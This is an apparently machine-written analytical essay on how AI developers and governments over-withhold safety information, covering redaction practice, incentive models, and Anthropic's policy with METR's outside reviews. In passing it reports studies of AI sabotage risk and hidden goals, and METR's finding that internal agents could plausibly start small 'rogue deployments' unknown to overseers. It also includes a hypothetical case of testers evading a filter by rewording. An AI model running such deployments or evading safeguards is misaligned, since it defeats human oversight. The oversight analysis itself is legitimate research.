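# Over-designation of sensitive AI safety information and how it can be challenged

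## What gets withheld about AI safety, and when it is too much

Companies that build advanced AI systems test them for dangerous abilities, add safeguards and record what goes wrong. They publish some of this information and withhold the rest, as do governments that test or use AI systems. A designation is a decision by a company or government to withhold or restrict a piece of information. Over-designation means withholding more information than the stated reason for secrecy justifies, or withholding it from more people or for longer than that reason justifies.

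Most disputes over designation are about specific lines in a document. To judge a dispute, an outsider needs to know roughly what the removed lines contain, who would use them, and what reason the company or agency gave for removing them.

### What there is to withhold

The results of dangerous-capability tests attract the most attention. These tests measure, for example, whether a model could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network. Developers usually publish the results in a model report, or system card, when they release the model. Governments want the results to set rules, and biosecurity researchers want them to check the method. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, and argues that outsiders need this evidence to avoid too much caution as well as too little. But a detailed result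 can show an attacker which model is most useful, and for which task.

Safeguard details include how a company's filters block dangerous answers, how it spots suspicious users, and how it protects the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. Outside testers and attackers both want these details so that they can look for weak points.

Training methods matter to safety researchers because a model's behaviour depends on what its developer trained it on and rewarded it for. Competitors want them too, and most of the harm from releasing them falls on the developer.

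Incident reports describe cases where a model did something harmful or an attacker got past the safeguards. Other developers can use them to fix the same flaws in their own systems, and regulators can use them to learn which safeguards fail in practice. A report released too early may describe a flaw that hasn't been fixed yet or expose the people involved.

Companies also use models for their own work before releasing them, and sometimes never release them. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argues that developers owe outsiders some assurance about these models too, since theft, misuse by staff and misbehaving AI agents are all possible before any customer has access. It also concedes that transparency sometimes conflicts with security, because a description of an unreleased model helps rivals plan and shows thieves what is worth stealing.

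### The grounds for withholding

Developers and governments give four main reasons for secrecy: commercial value, public safety, the security of systems, and national security. Hattingh (2025), in *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem*, found versions of all four in bills then before legislatures in New York, California, Michigan and Illinois. Companies' own lists are similar. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risk, lists legal compliance (including national security restrictions), intellectual property, public safety and personal privacy as reasons for withholding information, and allows for others.

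**Commercial value** is usually protected in law as a trade secret. The U.S. Code (2021) applies the term to "all forms and types" of business, scientific and technical information, including methods, processes and procedures, if the owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret and it has economic value, "actual or potential", from not being generally known. Under *Trade Secret—Defined*, a model jury instruction from the Ninth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, the information must actually be secret. Information that a competitor could readily work out by proper means does not qualify.

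Much of the information inside an AI company could qualify as a trade secret. Hattingh lists model architecture, training data, system prompts (the standing instructions a developer gives a model), computing resources, research ideas and knowledge of what does not work. Even the fact that a company is pursuing a particular capability might qualify, if the company guards that fact and a rival would profit from knowing it. The definition makes no exception for safety testing, so a new and efficient method of testing a model for danger could qualify too, because a competitor might well want it.

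The **public safety** case for withholding information rests on the idea of an information hazard. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines this as a risk arising from the spread of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea that a capable person could develop without being given the details. Sometimes showing that something is possible is enough. An attention hazard can come from facts already in print, because a publication that picks out potent options shortens the search for someone who wants to do harm and has a huge number of options to consider.

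The attention hazard is a real concern, but it can be raised against almost any discussion of a danger, since almost any discussion draws some attention to the danger. Secrecy can draw attention too. Bostrom warns that an adversary who notices an attempt to conceal an idea may infer that the idea is worth having.

**Security of systems** covers information that would help someone break into a company's computers or get past a model's filters. Unlike the recipe for a pathogen, much of this information becomes far less useful to an attacker once the company fixes the flaw it describes.

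**National security** overlaps with the other grounds, but here a government can decide to withhold information by formally classifying it. A company that holds classified information is not free to publish it.

Several grounds for withholding can apply to the same sentence in a document, so a company can cite whichever sounds best. Hattingh points out that courts often decide whether something is a trade secret only when someone litigates the question. Until then, a company can redact anything that is arguably a trade secret, including material it wants to hide for less legitimate reasons.

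### Too much, and too little

A company can over-designate safety information in three ways. It can remove too much text, for instance by cutting a whole page to protect one sentence. It can share the information with too few readers, for instance by withholding it from a government laboratory when it only needed to be kept from the public. Or it can withhold the information for too long, after the flaw is fixed or the competitive advantage is gone.

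The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) shows how a designation can be kept narrow. The Forum, an industry body of AI developers, sorts information from a biological safety evaluation into three tiers. General methods, headline findings and limitations go to the public. Full threat models (detailed accounts of who might attack and how) and in-depth methods go to trusted networks of government agencies, researchers and other developers. Specific vulnerabilities and training data stay with the developer and the few parties who need them in order to act. The Forum also allows wider sharing of a vulnerability once the developer has patched it, or after a preset period such as twelve months.

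The opposite error is under-designation, which means releasing information too widely or too soon when there was a sound reason to hold it. The best argument for caution is that nobody can take back a published protocol, while a company can always publish later what it wrongly withheld. The Frontier Model Forum applies this reasoning in its tiers, widening access only where there is high confidence that no hazard will follow.

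But lost time can also be irreversible. McCaslin and colleagues cite the drug company Merck, which obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years while patients went on taking it. Secrecy also hides mistakes. OpenAI reported in 2025 that its o3 model scored 59% on a virology troubleshooting test, the same as its predecessor o1. OpenAI had used a version with a single correct answer per question. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, later ran both models on a harder version that requires selecting every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% against 35% for o1. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) suggest in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* that the easier format may have hidden a real improvement. They could make that comparison because OpenAI had named the test and stated the format.

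A trade secret claim can be valid and still remove the passage that readers most need to understand a catastrophic risk. The definition of over-designation does not cover this harder case, because the company has withheld no more than its stated reason justifies. The dispute is over whether commercial value should be a good enough reason. Hattingh thinks it should not be when disclosure is necessary to inform the public about such risks.

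### Redactions and omissions

A redaction leaves a visible gap in a document, while an omission gives the reader no sign that anything is missing. Anthropic commits to disclosing every redaction in the public version of its risk reports, which are periodic assessments of catastrophic risk, and aims to give a brief reason for each. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, goes further in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It also addresses materiality, meaning whether the missing text would change a reader's judgment. The report opens by stating that, except where the text notes otherwise, the companies' redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions.

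Omissions come with no such statement, so readers need a checklist to find them. Reed and colleagues used the STREAM standard to check three model reports from spring 2025 that were among the most detailed of their time. The reports covered OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. None gave an example question from its chemical and biological benchmarks, full details of how testers drew out the model's abilities, or a concrete result that would have proved its conclusions wrong.

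Other gaps are harder to explain by secrecy. All three companies ran some version of the same virology test. Google gave confidence intervals for its result but left out the human experts' score, while the other two gave the experts' score but no confidence intervals. Danger or commercial value can hardly explain either omission when a competitor had published the same kind of detail about nearly the same test, so haste or habit seems more likely. The omissions still made a considerable difference to readers. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added published human scores, the model beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three, though the experts had faced a harder format on the virology test.

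The one respectable argument for omitting sensitive information without marking the gap is that a visible redaction, such as a black bar over the name of a virus, shows an attacker that the name matters. But nobody can challenge an unmarked omission, because readers cannot tell whether anyone decided to withhold something.

### One test report, line by line

Suppose a developer has tested a new model for biological risk and drafted a report with these contents:

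- **Sample item:** one question that names a dangerous virus, with the model's best answer, a nine-step laboratory protocol.
- **Size:** eighty questions, with ten runs of the full set.
- **Score:** 61% on average for the model, against 52% for virologists with doctorates.
- **Elicitation** (the work of drawing out the model's best performance): six weeks spent refining prompts, a literature-search tool, and extra training on a private set of laboratory records.
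- **Safeguard:** with the company's filter switched on, testers still got full answers to nine of the eighty questions by rewording them in a particular way.

The protocol should be withheld because it is clearly a data hazard, will be as dangerous in ten years as it is now, and adds little for readers. Removing the whole test item would withhold too much. McCaslin and colleagues print a mock example that blacks out the pathogen, the genetic target and the steps, but keeps the question's structure, the approximate length of each missing passage and its difficulty relative to the rest of the test.

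Informed people disagree about how much to publish on elicitation. A low score may only mean that the testers prompted the model badly, so a reader who knows nothing about their effort cannot trust a reassuring result. But a full account would also show readers how to get more out of the model. The Frontier Model Forum suggests publishing the hours spent and general principles such as tool use, and sharing the details only within trusted networks, though it notes that many experts wanted them public. McCaslin and colleagues want a public list of the methods. Where only sensitive details could prove the work was rigorous, they want an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, to see those details and vouch for them in the report. Under either approach, the six weeks and the search tool can stay in the invented report. The company could withhold the exact prompts on safety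 grounds, and it has a fair commercial case for withholding the private training records.

No ground for withholding information covers the number of questions or runs. Knowing that a test had eighty questions doesn't help an attacker, but readers need that number to judge how reliable the score is. If the questions are a random sample of all the questions the testers might have asked, the usual 95% margin of error on a score of 61% is up to about eleven points either way, so the model's nine-point lead over the virologists could be due to chance in which questions were chosen. With eight hundred questions, the margin would fall below four points.

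The case for publishing the score is nearly as clear. A company might call it a trade secret because it reveals what the model can do. That argument has some force for an unreleased model but is weak for one on sale, because a competitor can buy access and run its own tests. Public safety is also a weak reason to withhold the score, because a percentage contains no instructions for causing harm. The Frontier Model Forum puts accuracy figures and comparisons with humans in its public tier, but says a developer whose model has crossed a danger threshold may choose to publish little beyond the overall level of risk. Some of the experts it consulted would demand more openness when a developer claims that its model lacks a dangerous ability, since there is then less to hide and the public is relying on the claim.

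The company is right to keep the rewording that gets past the filter private until it has a fix, because it is a working attack. The case for withholding the bare fact that the filter failed on nine questions is weaker, though the Frontier Model Forum would hold back findings that point to an exploitable weakness until the developer has repaired it. The worry is that news of one successful attack encourages others to look for it. But customers and regulators are relying on the filter in the meantime, and attackers hardly need the hint, since McCaslin and colleagues describe many existing safeguards as brittle and fairly easy to get around. Security therefore justifies a delay at most. If the company repairs the filter in March, it has no security reason to leave the nine questions out of its next report.

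## Why secrecy labels tend to spread

The person who withholds a line of a report rarely answers to the people who wanted to read it. Most research on how this affects secrecy concerns the US government, and two accounts cover most of the subject. *Rethinking Classification* (1997) is part of the report of the Moynihan Commission, a bipartisan body that Congress set up to study official secrecy. Goitein and Shapiro (2011) wrote *Reducing Overclassification Through Accountability* for the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University. Both accounts rely heavily on earlier inquiries and statements by insiders, so they are better guides to why officials classify too much than to how often they do.

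### Blame and cost

An official who releases something sensitive can face punishment and public condemnation, while one who withholds something harmless risks almost nothing. In 1956 a Defense Department committee noticed that senior officials often criticised subordinates for letting information out but rarely for over-protecting it, so subordinates tended to withhold it. Goitein and Shapiro found the same habit half a century later, even though by 2011 an agency could suspend or dismiss someone for classifying too much, including through negligence. As far as they could tell, no classifier had ever lost their job or their authority to classify for that reason.

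Agencies would also have struggled to find anyone to punish for over-classification. In 2005 the government's classification oversight office visited eighteen agencies. Seven had no programme for inspecting their own work, and seven more ran inspections without reviewing any classified documents.

Needless secrecy mostly harms people other than the official who applies the label. Goitein and Shapiro describe the harm as certain but widely dispersed, and hard to trace to any one official. Even the direct expense is remote from the person applying the label. The Moynihan Commission estimated that government and industry spent over $5.6 billion protecting classified information in 1995, excluding the CIA. Needless secrecy also weakens the protection of real secrets, because people who see trivial papers marked secret stop taking the marking seriously.

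Haste also leads to over-classification. Deciding that a document is safe to release takes a careful review, while classifying it can take a few clicks on a menu with default settings. Former staff of the Secretary of Defense's office admitted that, for lack of time, they classified nearly all the papers they wrote before a decision.

### Copied markings and vague standards

Most classification involves little new judgment. The Moynihan Commission found that 94% of classification actions over six years were derivative, meaning that someone marked a new document because it repeated or followed information already classified. Fewer than 5,400 people had the authority to classify information originally, but about three million government and industry employees could apply those decisions to new documents, and many did so without realising it.

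Copying spreads a marking to material that never needed it. One intelligence agency classified a memo about a family day because the person who signed it was under cover, though leaving out the name would have solved the problem. An entire meeting agenda was marked secret because of one word. When the Commission's staff asked why certain slides were classified, one answer was "This is just the way we prepare our materials."

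The standards themselves give little guidance. US officials choose between three levels of classification according to whether disclosure could cause "damage", "serious damage" or "exceptionally grave damage", and reasonable people disagree about which level applies. This vagueness leads to too much secrecy, rather than to mistakes in both directions, because officials settle doubtful cases in the way that protects them from blame. Better wording was clearly not enough to stop this. A 1995 executive order told officials not to classify information if they had significant doubt about the need, but two years later the Commission still found them classifying more by rote than by reason.

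### Embarrassment and commercial advantage

Officials sometimes use secrecy to hide embarrassing or unlawful conduct. In 1947 an official at the US Atomic Energy Commission told staff to classify documents about radiation experiments on people if the documents might upset the public or lead to lawsuits. Executive orders now forbid classifying information to hide embarrassment or lawbreaking, but Goitein and Shapiro point out that the ban depends on the classifier's intent. A classifier who can cite even a weak security concern therefore has a defence.

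Secrecy also brings status. A general told one expert on government secrecy that he read only papers marked "Top Secret". Stories like these show that the motives exist, but not how much secrecy each one produces.

Disclosure can hurt a company's sales as well as its reputation. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) points out that evidence of harm can lead to regulation that reduces profits, which gives an industry reason to obstruct that evidence. It predicts that AI companies will behave much as tobacco and asbestos companies did.

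*Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development* (Ezell and Bucknall, 2025) draws on the history of the tobacco, drug and chemical industries to describe four ways in which AI developers could obscure risks. A company can influence which research gets done and how (information generation), control what it shares inside and outside the company (visibility), shape how far people trust the evidence (perceived credibility), or avoid recognising a risk at all (acknowledgement). Redaction is a form of control over visibility, so a rule about redaction does not address the other three.

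Tobacco companies tried to keep sensitive findings from being written down, so that there would be no document to redact or withhold. *INDRA* (2026), which presents a search tool for industry archives, mentions "caution in writing" seminars run by the industry's lawyers.

Manufacturers of PFAS, the long-lasting chemicals used in non-stick pans and stain repellents, suppressed evidence of their toxicity for decades. *The Devil they Knew* (Gaber, Bero and Woodruff, 2023) examines 39 internal documents, which show that the manufacturers knew by 1970 that PFAS were highly toxic when inhaled, about forty years before the public health community did. The documents came from a lawyer who had sued the chemical company DuPont, so they are not a random sample of the companies' files, but they do establish what the companies knew and when.

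Unpublished drug trials can sometimes be counted. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy of treatments* followed 105 trials of antidepressants, of which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) judged 53 positive and 52 negative or questionable. All but one of the positive trials were published, compared with 25 of the others. Ten of those 25 were presented as positive in articles that left out unfavourable outcomes or changed the main outcome. The researchers could find the missing trials only because companies must register with the FDA every trial they intend to use for approval.

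The comparison with other industries shows what companies can do when bad news would cost them money and nobody outside has a list of the tests they ran. It doesn't prove that AI developers behave the same way, because historians know most about the industries whose files came out in court, and those are likely to be among the worst.

### A small model of the decision

A simple model, with numbers invented for illustration, helps separate these causes. The Moynihan Commission, however, warned against reducing classification to mathematical formulas.

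Let p be the chance that releasing a piece of information leads to harm, H the size of that harm, and B the public benefit of release. Society should withhold the information if

p × H > B.

The official who decides faces different stakes. Let L be the blame the official would bear if harm followed, and s the share of the public benefit that the official feels. The official withholds if

p × L > s × B.

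Suppose p is 1%, H and L are both 100, B is 5 and s is 0.1. The expected harm is 1 and the benefit is 5, so society should release the information. But an official who is honest and judges the risk correctly will still withhold it, because the expected blame is 1 and the felt benefit is only 0.5.

With these numbers, society should withhold information only when the chance of harm is above 5% (B divided by H), but the official withholds it whenever the chance is above 0.5% (s × B divided by L). Information with a chance of harm between 0.5% and 5% is therefore over-designated. This happens whenever the official bears a larger share of the harm than of the benefit.

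If publishing a bad test result would embarrass a company or cost it money, the company has a reason to withhold the result, even when publication would benefit others and has no chance of causing harm. Vague secrecy standards let the company describe that decision as caution.

Now suppose the official pays a penalty F for needless secrecy, and an auditor finds it with probability q. The official withholds only if

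p × L > s × B + q × F.

With q at 0.1 and F at 6, the right side rises from 0.5 to 1.1. The expected blame is still 1, so the official releases the information.

That penalty is enough for this case but leaves most of the gap open, since the official still withholds anything with a chance of harm above 1.1%. Closing the gap entirely would take a penalty of 45 at the same detection rate. If auditors could not tell justified secrecy from needless secrecy, a penalty of 60 would raise the official's threshold to 6.5%, above the level at which society wants secrecy.

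Goitein and Shapiro propose reforms that would change several of these quantities. Spot audits with escalating consequences would raise q and F. Protecting staff who leave ambiguous information unmarked when they copy from classified sources would lower L. Small cash awards for successful challenges would give colleagues a reason to look for unnecessary markings.

*Reducing Overclassification Through Accountability* also proposes that officials write a short explanation each time they classify something. The Federation of American Scientists, in a response with the same title (FAS, 2011), called a pilot project sensible but doubted that explanations would necessarily reduce classification. That doubt is reasonable, because an official who overestimates the danger can write a sincere explanation, and the proposal would not penalize a good-faith mistake unless an auditor disagreed.

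The PFAS case shows how small the penalty for withholding information can be. In 2004, the US Environmental Protection Agency pursued DuPont for failing to disclose what it knew about one of these chemicals. DuPont settled for $10.25 million plus $6.2 million for environmental projects, the largest civil penalty under US environmental statutes at the time. Gaber and colleagues note that this was less than 2% of one year's revenue from the chemical. Personal injury claims later came to $670.7 million, but they came decades after the early findings and depended on lawsuits that many injured people could not have brought without the hidden documents.

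### Objections to the model

The model leaves out the fact that nobody can undo a release. The Moynihan Commission cites the case of Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who sold secrets to Moscow, as a reminder that exposing a source can get that source killed.

Irreversibility can justify waiting even when the expected harm is smaller than the benefit. In the example, releasing the information now is worth 4, the benefit of 5 minus an expected harm of 1. Suppose that waiting a year reduces the benefit by 0.5 but reveals for certain whether the information is dangerous. Waiting is then worth about 4.5, because society gets the remaining benefit in 99 cases out of 100 and avoids the harm in the other. If nobody learns anything during the year, waiting is worth only 3.5. The argument therefore supports a delay until a set review date, but not an indefinite label that nobody reviews.

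Harmless facts can also become dangerous in combination. In 1986 the US government worried that adversaries could assemble sensitive technical information from unclassified databases, and proposed a new category of "sensitive but unclassified" information. It dropped the proposal after an outcry over government control of commercial data. The worry was sound, and a model that assesses each fact separately will miss dangerous combinations.

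Suppose five facts are each worth 1 to the public and harmless alone, but together create a 20% chance of a harm of 100. Releasing all five brings a benefit of 5 and an expected harm of 20. Releasing four brings a benefit of 4 and no harm, as long as nobody can find the fifth elsewhere. So the risk justifies withholding one fact, but not all five. But an official who sees only one of the five cannot know whether it is the one to withhold, and almost any fact might be part of some dangerous set.

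Defenders also need to combine fragments of information. The 9/11 Commission found that excessive secrecy had made it harder for US agencies to put their clues together.

Another reply is that AI developers gain more from openness than the model assumes, so s should be higher. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) argues that publishing independently verified safety information would protect careful developers from lawsuits. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that better documentation of risk management could reduce developers' costs and improve safety. If s were 0.3 instead of 0.1, the felt benefit would be 1.5 and the decision-maker would release the information without the threat of a penalty.

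This is a good reason to expect careful companies to publish good results, but a much weaker reason to expect companies to publish bad ones. According to the same California report, companies with suspect practices are likely to be the most exposed to lawsuits. The risk of exposure did not persuade tobacco companies to be open about what they knew, and their reputations were irreversibly damaged when litigation revealed it. A developer can also get some of the benefits of disclosure by sharing information privately. The Frontier Model Forum (2026) recommends building information channels for managing frontier AI risks, and a developer could benefit from warnings passed between companies without informing the public.

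Catastrophic harms are a more serious difficulty. If H is a million, a 1 in 100,000 chance of harm gives an expected harm of 10, and society should withhold information worth 5. But the official's blame does not grow in proportion, because a person can lose at most their career and a company at most its value. If L is still 100, the expected blame is 0.001 and the official releases the information. The same incentives can therefore produce too much secrecy about ordinary risks and too little about extreme ones.

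But nobody can measure a chance of one in 100,000 for an event that has never happened. If the true figure were one in ten million, the expected harm would be 0.1 and society should release the information. Whoever supplies the estimate therefore effectively decides the case. A claim of catastrophic risk needs to explain specifically how the information would help cause the harm, and someone other than the company needs to check that explanation.

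### What the model predicts

If officials label information secret because they fear blame, later reviewers with less at stake should often remove the labels. A high reversal rate would be only moderate evidence of this, because challengers pick the labels that look weakest. Reviewing a random sample of labels would be a better test. Fear of blame should also lead officials to label more information after a damaging leak, including unrelated information that is no more dangerous than before.

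People should make fewer secrecy claims when they have to justify them and face a real chance of a penalty. If the number of claims falls without any increase in harm, many of them were probably unnecessary. If the number barely changes, either the penalty was too small or the people making the claims believed in them, as the Federation of American Scientists suspected some would.

Companies probably withhold bad news more often than equally sensitive good news. A company worried only about helping attackers would treat a reassuring test result and an alarming one the same way if both revealed the same method.

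Penalizing only redactions would probably push companies to leave information out entirely or not run tests at all. A fall in redactions would then be a poor measure of success unless someone also checked what companies had stopped reporting.

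## How developers redact their risk reports and what outside reviewers found

An auditor can discourage needless secrecy only by reading what a company withheld and judging its reasons. The closest thing AI developers have to an auditor is an outside reviewer they invite. Anthropic has written rules for these reviews, and METR, a nonprofit evaluator, reviewed Anthropic's risk assessments in October 2025, March 2026 and May 2026. METR has also worked with OpenAI, Google and Meta under terms it negotiated case by case.

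### How Anthropic's policy works

Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. Its staff write the report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is responsible for carrying out the policy, approve it and then share it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. Anthropic says it will aim to minimise redactions in both the public version and the version most employees see.

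The list of permitted grounds for redaction is open-ended and its terms are broad, so it sets few limits, and any real restraint has to come from people who can read the redacted text. Legal compliance includes contracts with other organisations, so Anthropic can make a fact redactable by promising a partner to keep it confidential. Intellectual property includes any confidential business information, not just trade secrets.

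Anthropic's promise to disclose every redaction dates only from version 3.4 of the policy, which took effect on July 8, 2026. Anthropic says its previous report already met this standard, so the rule mainly guards against backsliding. Readers may not learn much from the reasons given for redactions, since Anthropic expects many of them to be very general.

Anthropic had previously promised the unredacted report to all staff with regular clearance. In the same version, it promises the full text to at least 200 employees and a minimally redacted version to the rest of the regular-clearance staff. Anthropic says some information may be important to the risk assessment but too sensitive to share so widely, especially as the company grows.

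That is a reasonable security argument, because every extra reader could leak the report. But Anthropic also relies on these readers as a check, pointing out that employees who have the full report can object if they think the public version hides too much. The policy sets a minimum number of readers but no rule for choosing them, so the 200 might include most, or only a few, of the safety researchers who could spot a problem.

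#### When outside review is compulsory

Anthropic must have an outsider review a report only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and is also "significantly redacted".

A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the policy's threshold for automating AI research. One way to cross it is for Anthropic's models to become able to replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic defines as within a factor of five. The other is for AI progress to become twice as fast as before, with automation plausibly responsible for much of the change. Version 3.4 makes clear that a steady or slowing pace would not count, even if Anthropic estimated that progress would have been far slower without AI.

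A report is significantly redacted if the redactions remove information that a reasonable outside safety researcher would consider important, to the point that readers of the public version could not meaningfully assess whether they agree with the conclusions. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the board and the Trust can each decide whether a report meets this definition.

Requiring both conditions leaves a large gap. Suppose Anthropic releases a model that could help a well-funded team design a new biological weapon, and blacks out most of the chapter on how it tested the model. If the model cannot yet automate AI research, the policy does not require any outsider to read that chapter. Yet companies have the best public-safety reasons to redact material on biology, so readers most need outside review there. Anthropic defends its policy by saying that no established organisations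 or procedures exist for this work, and that it is treating outside review as an experiment. That is a good reason to start small, but not a reason to make the trigger depend on AI research alone.

The Trust can partly close the gap. Since April 2026 it has had the power to request a review of any risk report, in public or in private. The blogger thezvi (2026) writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust had not used this power for the August 2026 report.

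#### What the reviewer sees and judges

Anthropic chooses the reviewer after consulting the board and with the Trust's approval. The reviewer needs experience in testing for dangerous AI capabilities and some incentive to be candid. Anthropic rules out organisations and individual reviewers with a financial interest in the company, as well as individual reviewers who have a close personal relationship with anyone who works there.

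Reviewers in this process see almost everything in the report. Anthropic can hide text from them only to obey the law or protect its legal rights, and says it will not do so merely because the text is sensitive or might leak. Version 3.4 also lets Anthropic give different sections to different reviewers, as long as each section goes to at least one of them. This allows a biologist to review the biology sections, but could also mean that no outside reviewer sees the whole argument.

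The reviewer receives the report within a week of when the board and the Trust receive it, and Anthropic asks for public comments within 30 days. By then the chief executive has approved the report. Anthropic says it will try to work towards finishing the outside review before the board and the Trust do theirs.

Besides assessing the report's evidence and reasoning, the reviewer applies four tests to the redactions:

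- **Scope:** what kind of information Anthropic removed, and how much.
- **Justification:** whether the reviewer agrees with the reasons Anthropic gave in public.
- **Balance:** whether the redactions weigh the company's legitimate interests fairly against society's interest in transparency.
- **Materiality:** whether any redaction matters to a point on which the reviewer substantively disagrees with the report.

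The materiality test is narrower than it sounds because, as written, it doesn't count a redaction as material if the reviewer agrees with the report. If the only convincing evidence that a model is safe is in a redacted paragraph, a reviewer who reads it and is convinced will agree with the report. The redaction then isn't material, even though public readers can't see the evidence that would have convinced them too. A better test would also cover cases where the reviewer's agreement depends on redacted text.

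The reviewer may publish anything that is not confidential, including criticism of how Anthropic behaved during the review. But Anthropic does not promise to restore a redacted passage that the reviewer thinks should be public, so the reviewer's main power is to embarrass the company by publicly objecting to the redaction.

### What METR found in Anthropic's reports

METR's three reviews were voluntary trials, and none took place under Anthropic's compulsory procedure. The first came before that procedure existed, and the other two covered Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models, which Anthropic judged to be below the threshold. METR still used the same four tests in the two reviews that examined redactions.

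#### October 2025

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examines Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed very little risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions by the model itself that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic gave METR the full draft and the version it planned to publish, so METR could compare the two.

The redactions were fairly small and covered how Anthropic filtered its training data and trained its models, how the models differed between generations, and the state of its internal research. Anthropic said it made them to prevent misuse and protect commercially sensitive information. METR agreed with both reasons. It thought the details would plausibly help competitors, and that publishing them would do little for transparency or safety, or even do harm. It also confirmed that Anthropic had marked every redaction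 where it occurred.

METR did ask for one change. Part of the argument depended on Opus 4 not being dramatically more capable than an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, and on Opus 4.1 being similar to Opus 4. Anthropic had redacted the information behind both claims. METR suggested telling readers what kind of evidence it had seen, and Anthropic did so in the final report. The report included an estimate of the increase in effective compute, which measures how much computation a model's performance would have required if the algorithms had stayed the same.

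METR considered these the only redactions that were material to its assessment. Here "material" meant that the hidden information supported a conclusion METR accepted, which is the more sensible meaning of the word. The summary was a good compromise because readers learned from it that a hidden number mattered and that an outsider had seen it. But METR could not directly verify the number, so even a reviewer with full access to a document may still have to rely on the company's word for what is in it.

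#### March 2026

Anthropic (2026) had promised sabotage reports for models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, because it was struggling more to confidently rule out that its models had reached the automation threshold. METR reviewed two drafts of the Opus 4.6 report and published both reviews in March (METR, 2026).

Anthropic redacted five passages from its sabotage risk report. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) concluded that publishing any of them would have had downsides for the company without much improving the public's understanding of the risk. The redacted text did not greatly influence METR's own conclusions either.

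METR was less satisfied with the details. Anthropic had labelled four of the passages as intellectual property, but one of them contained none, though METR accepted that it was commercially sensitive. Anthropic had labelled the fifth passage as a public safety redaction, and METR thought the label should also have mentioned operational security, since the information would have affected the company's own protection. METR also thought that Anthropic could have published some of the information in one passage with little harm to itself.

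These faults are minor, but public readers have no way to catch them because they see only the label, such as "intellectual property", and not the text that was removed. Two of the five labels were wrong or incomplete, and the partly publishable passage is a small case of over-designation. Anthropic knew that METR would check these redactions, so there is no reason to think unchecked labels are more accurate.

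METR's review improved the rest of the report more than the redactions. In the February draft, METR found significant problems with the reasoning behind Anthropic's claim that its training was unlikely to produce dangerous hidden goals. After Anthropic revised the draft, METR rated that reasoning sufficient. In all, the revisions led METR to drop two significant issues and six minor ones.

#### May 2026

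METR next reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report about AI automating research. Anthropic did not ask METR to comment on any redactions in it. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) was still the most critical of the three reviews. It accepts the conclusion that the risk was very low, but finds the report's evidence inadequate to establish it.

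METR accepted the conclusion largely because of evidence from outside the original report, including its own tests and months of people using Opus 4.6 without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of research. It would probably have disagreed based on the original report alone.

METR again wrote two versions of its review, one about the report as it stood and one that assumed Anthropic would make certain corrections. It recommends that readers use the original (METR, 2026). That is the right choice for anyone judging disclosure, because the corrected version omits a serious complaint about how Anthropic had presented its evidence.

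### What other developers let METR publish

OpenAI, Google and Meta have each given METR private information on terms that left them some control over what the public learned. The redactions in these projects were to METR's writing, whereas in Anthropic's reviews METR was asked to judge the company's redactions of its own report.

In its 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5, METR withheld some details and wording of a questionnaire OpenAI had answered, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some background on an interim report METR had sent to OpenAI. METR staff member Lucas Sato listed these redactions in reply to an online question. He said none of them affected METR's conclusions or tone, and that he thought a company review was reasonable for a public document that nobody intended as robust formal oversight.

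The same arrangement continued in 2026, when METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a nondisclosure agreement and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post about it. Legal staff have an obvious reason to look for confidential material, but it is harder to see why communications staff should approve an independent evaluation unless the company is also protecting its image.

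#### The Frontier Risk Report

METR got better terms for its *Frontier Risk Report*, which it published in May 2026. METR assessed whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly could start small rogue deployments but could not make them very hard to shut down.

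Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, and answered questions about how it used and monitored them. METR then wrote a private report for each company. It also wrote a public report, and each company chose which of its non-public facts METR could include. The companies saw a draft of the public report a week before publication but had no right to approve it.

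The companies still had a lot of control over which facts were published. Each could remove or anonymise any non-public information about itself, and METR mentioned a redaction only when it judged it highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. Companies removed a number of interesting details that supported METR's main claims, and the text does not note these removals. The assurance at the front of the report that there were no other important redactions therefore means only that METR thought its conclusions were sound without the missing material, however much was removed.

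Each company could also withdraw without the public learning that it had taken part, as long as it did so before approving the use of its private information. METR prepared the private reports before that approval, so a company could read METR's findings before deciding whether to withdraw.

A company's silent exit can distort the published report. Suppose ten companies join a review and two of them have a serious problem. One of the two reads its private report and leaves. The published report then covers nine companies and finds a serious problem at one of them, or 11% instead of 20%. If the exit were public, readers would at least know which company to ask about, but when it is silent they cannot tell whether an absent company withdrew, refused to take part or was never invited. For example, xAI is not among METR's four participants, and readers cannot conclude anything about xAI from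 that alone.

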